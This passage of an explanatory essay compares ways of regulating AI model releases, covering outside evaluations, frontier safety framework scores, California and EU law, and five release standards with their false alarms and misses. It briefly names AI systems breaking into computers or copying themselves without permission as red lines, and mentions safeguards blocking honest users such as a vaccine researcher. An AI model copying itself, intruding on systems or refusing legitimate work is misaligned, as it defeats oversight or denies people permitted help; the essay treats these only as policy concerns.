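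Developers produce most of this evidence themselves, and outside testers usually see only part of it. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research, with ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR says it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The test provides useful independent evidence about research ability, but it doesn't certify the model or cover weapons.

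*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the written policies of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero for plans to identify unknown risks. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

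The policies now have some legal force. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a Californian law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. It isn't clear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, because a promise that a company "may consider" a pause is hard to break.

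Outside evaluators could check more if they worked inside the companies. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that by late 2026, OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had set out what he thought AI legislation should contain.

### Approval for a stated use

In the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer has to state what its medical device is for, and regulators judge the evidence against that statement. This lets them avoid the question of what the device could do in every possible use. To evaluate software that looks for pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays, for example, testers can run it on X-rays with known diagnoses and count the errors. If the manufacturer later wants to market the software for detecting lung cancer, it needs new evidence and normally a new application. A doctor may still use a device for something else, but the approval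 doesn't cover that use.

The EU AI Act also started from a system's "intended purpose", a notion that Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace to product safety law. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, a system's intended purpose helped determine whether it was high-risk and so which safety requirements it had to meet. Software for deciding immigration cases, for example, could be high-risk whatever method it used. GPT-3, which had no intended purpose, had already come out in June 2020. Boine and Rolnick argue that lawmakers recognised the gap only after ChatGPT became popular, and then added rules for general-purpose models that fit poorly into a text designed around end uses.

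Boine and Rolnick wrote about a draft from June 2023. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps both approaches. Systems with high-risk purposes have their own requirements, and a company that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

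Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation. The risks depend on how a model is used, so a rule for the model itself has to rely on technical features such as computation, which are often poor indicators of harm. For example, a computation threshold would treat O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models alike, although filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of weapons-related biology. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects instead.

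That works well for hiring, lending and medicine, where a company has to declare what it is doing, but badly for the payroll server, because a criminal won't declare a planned break-in. For harms like this, a regulator has to choose between acting on the model or its safeguards before release and relying on potential victims' defences.

### Five standards and their costs

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the most demanding standard for releasing a model, which is that developers should have to prove their systems safe before deployment. They would start by proving that the systems won't cross clear "red lines", such as breaking into other computers or copying themselves without permission. This would put the whole burden on the people who profit from the system and know most about it. No developer can currently give such a proof for a large language model, so a strict application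 of the standard would keep these models off the market until someone could. Russell sees this as a reason to build AI differently.

A regulator could instead limit the probability of harm, as regulators do in some other dangerous industries. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a method that would estimate this probability for each action an AI system is about to take. It uses the most pessimistic plausible theory from a set of theories about how the world works. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%, another has a 9% chance and puts it at 1%, and a third has a 1% chance and puts it at 30%. The average risk is about 0.5%, which would satisfy a limit of 1%. But if the third theory counts as plausible, the method uses its 30% figure and blocks the action. The estimate's accuracy depends on the list of theories, and nobody has shown how to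 compute the estimate reliably for a large general-purpose system.

The companies' precautionary threshold is easier to apply because it doesn't require a probability. It mainly burdens honest users who run into unnecessary safeguards. Its main weakness is that the company that wants to sell the model also decides how much doubt is enough to require safeguards.

Safety engineers such as Khlaaf prefer to approve each use separately. This produces the most specific evidence, but a company with 200 uses for a model would need 200 assessments, and small companies might be unable to afford even one.

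Gebru and Torres would avoid the problem by building only systems with a defined scope, because they believe nobody can properly test systems without one. Society would then lose the benefits of general-purpose models, including uses nobody has thought of yet. The standard would also have to apply almost everywhere, because one developer who ignored it could release a model to the whole world.

Each standard can fail in two ways. A false alarm blocks something harmless, and a miss lets something dangerous through:

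| Standard | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before deployment | A safe medical assistant stays off the market because nobody can prove that it is safe | The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false in the real world |
| Quantified risk limit | An unlikely theory predicts harm, so the system blocks a useful action | The true theory wasn't on the list, and the real risk is far above the estimate |
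| Precautionary threshold | Classifiers stop a vaccine researcher although the model couldn't have helped an attacker | The company decides that a threshold hasn't been reached, and an attacker gets more out of the model than its testers did |
| Approval by use | A hospital waits a year for permission to use a tool that works | Someone uses an approved tool, or the model behind it, for a purpose that nobody assessed |
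| No systems without a defined scope | Nobody builds a general model that would have done much more good than harm | A narrow system causes the harm, or a developer elsewhere builds the general model anyway |

Some of these standards can work together. A hospital could need approval for a diagnostic tool while the developer of the underlying model applies a precautionary threshold for biological weapons. A regulator could also set a numerical limit to replace the developer's own judgement of how much doubt is acceptable. Russell's standard and Gebru and Torres's are harder to combine with current practice, because most of today's general-purpose models would not be on sale under either.
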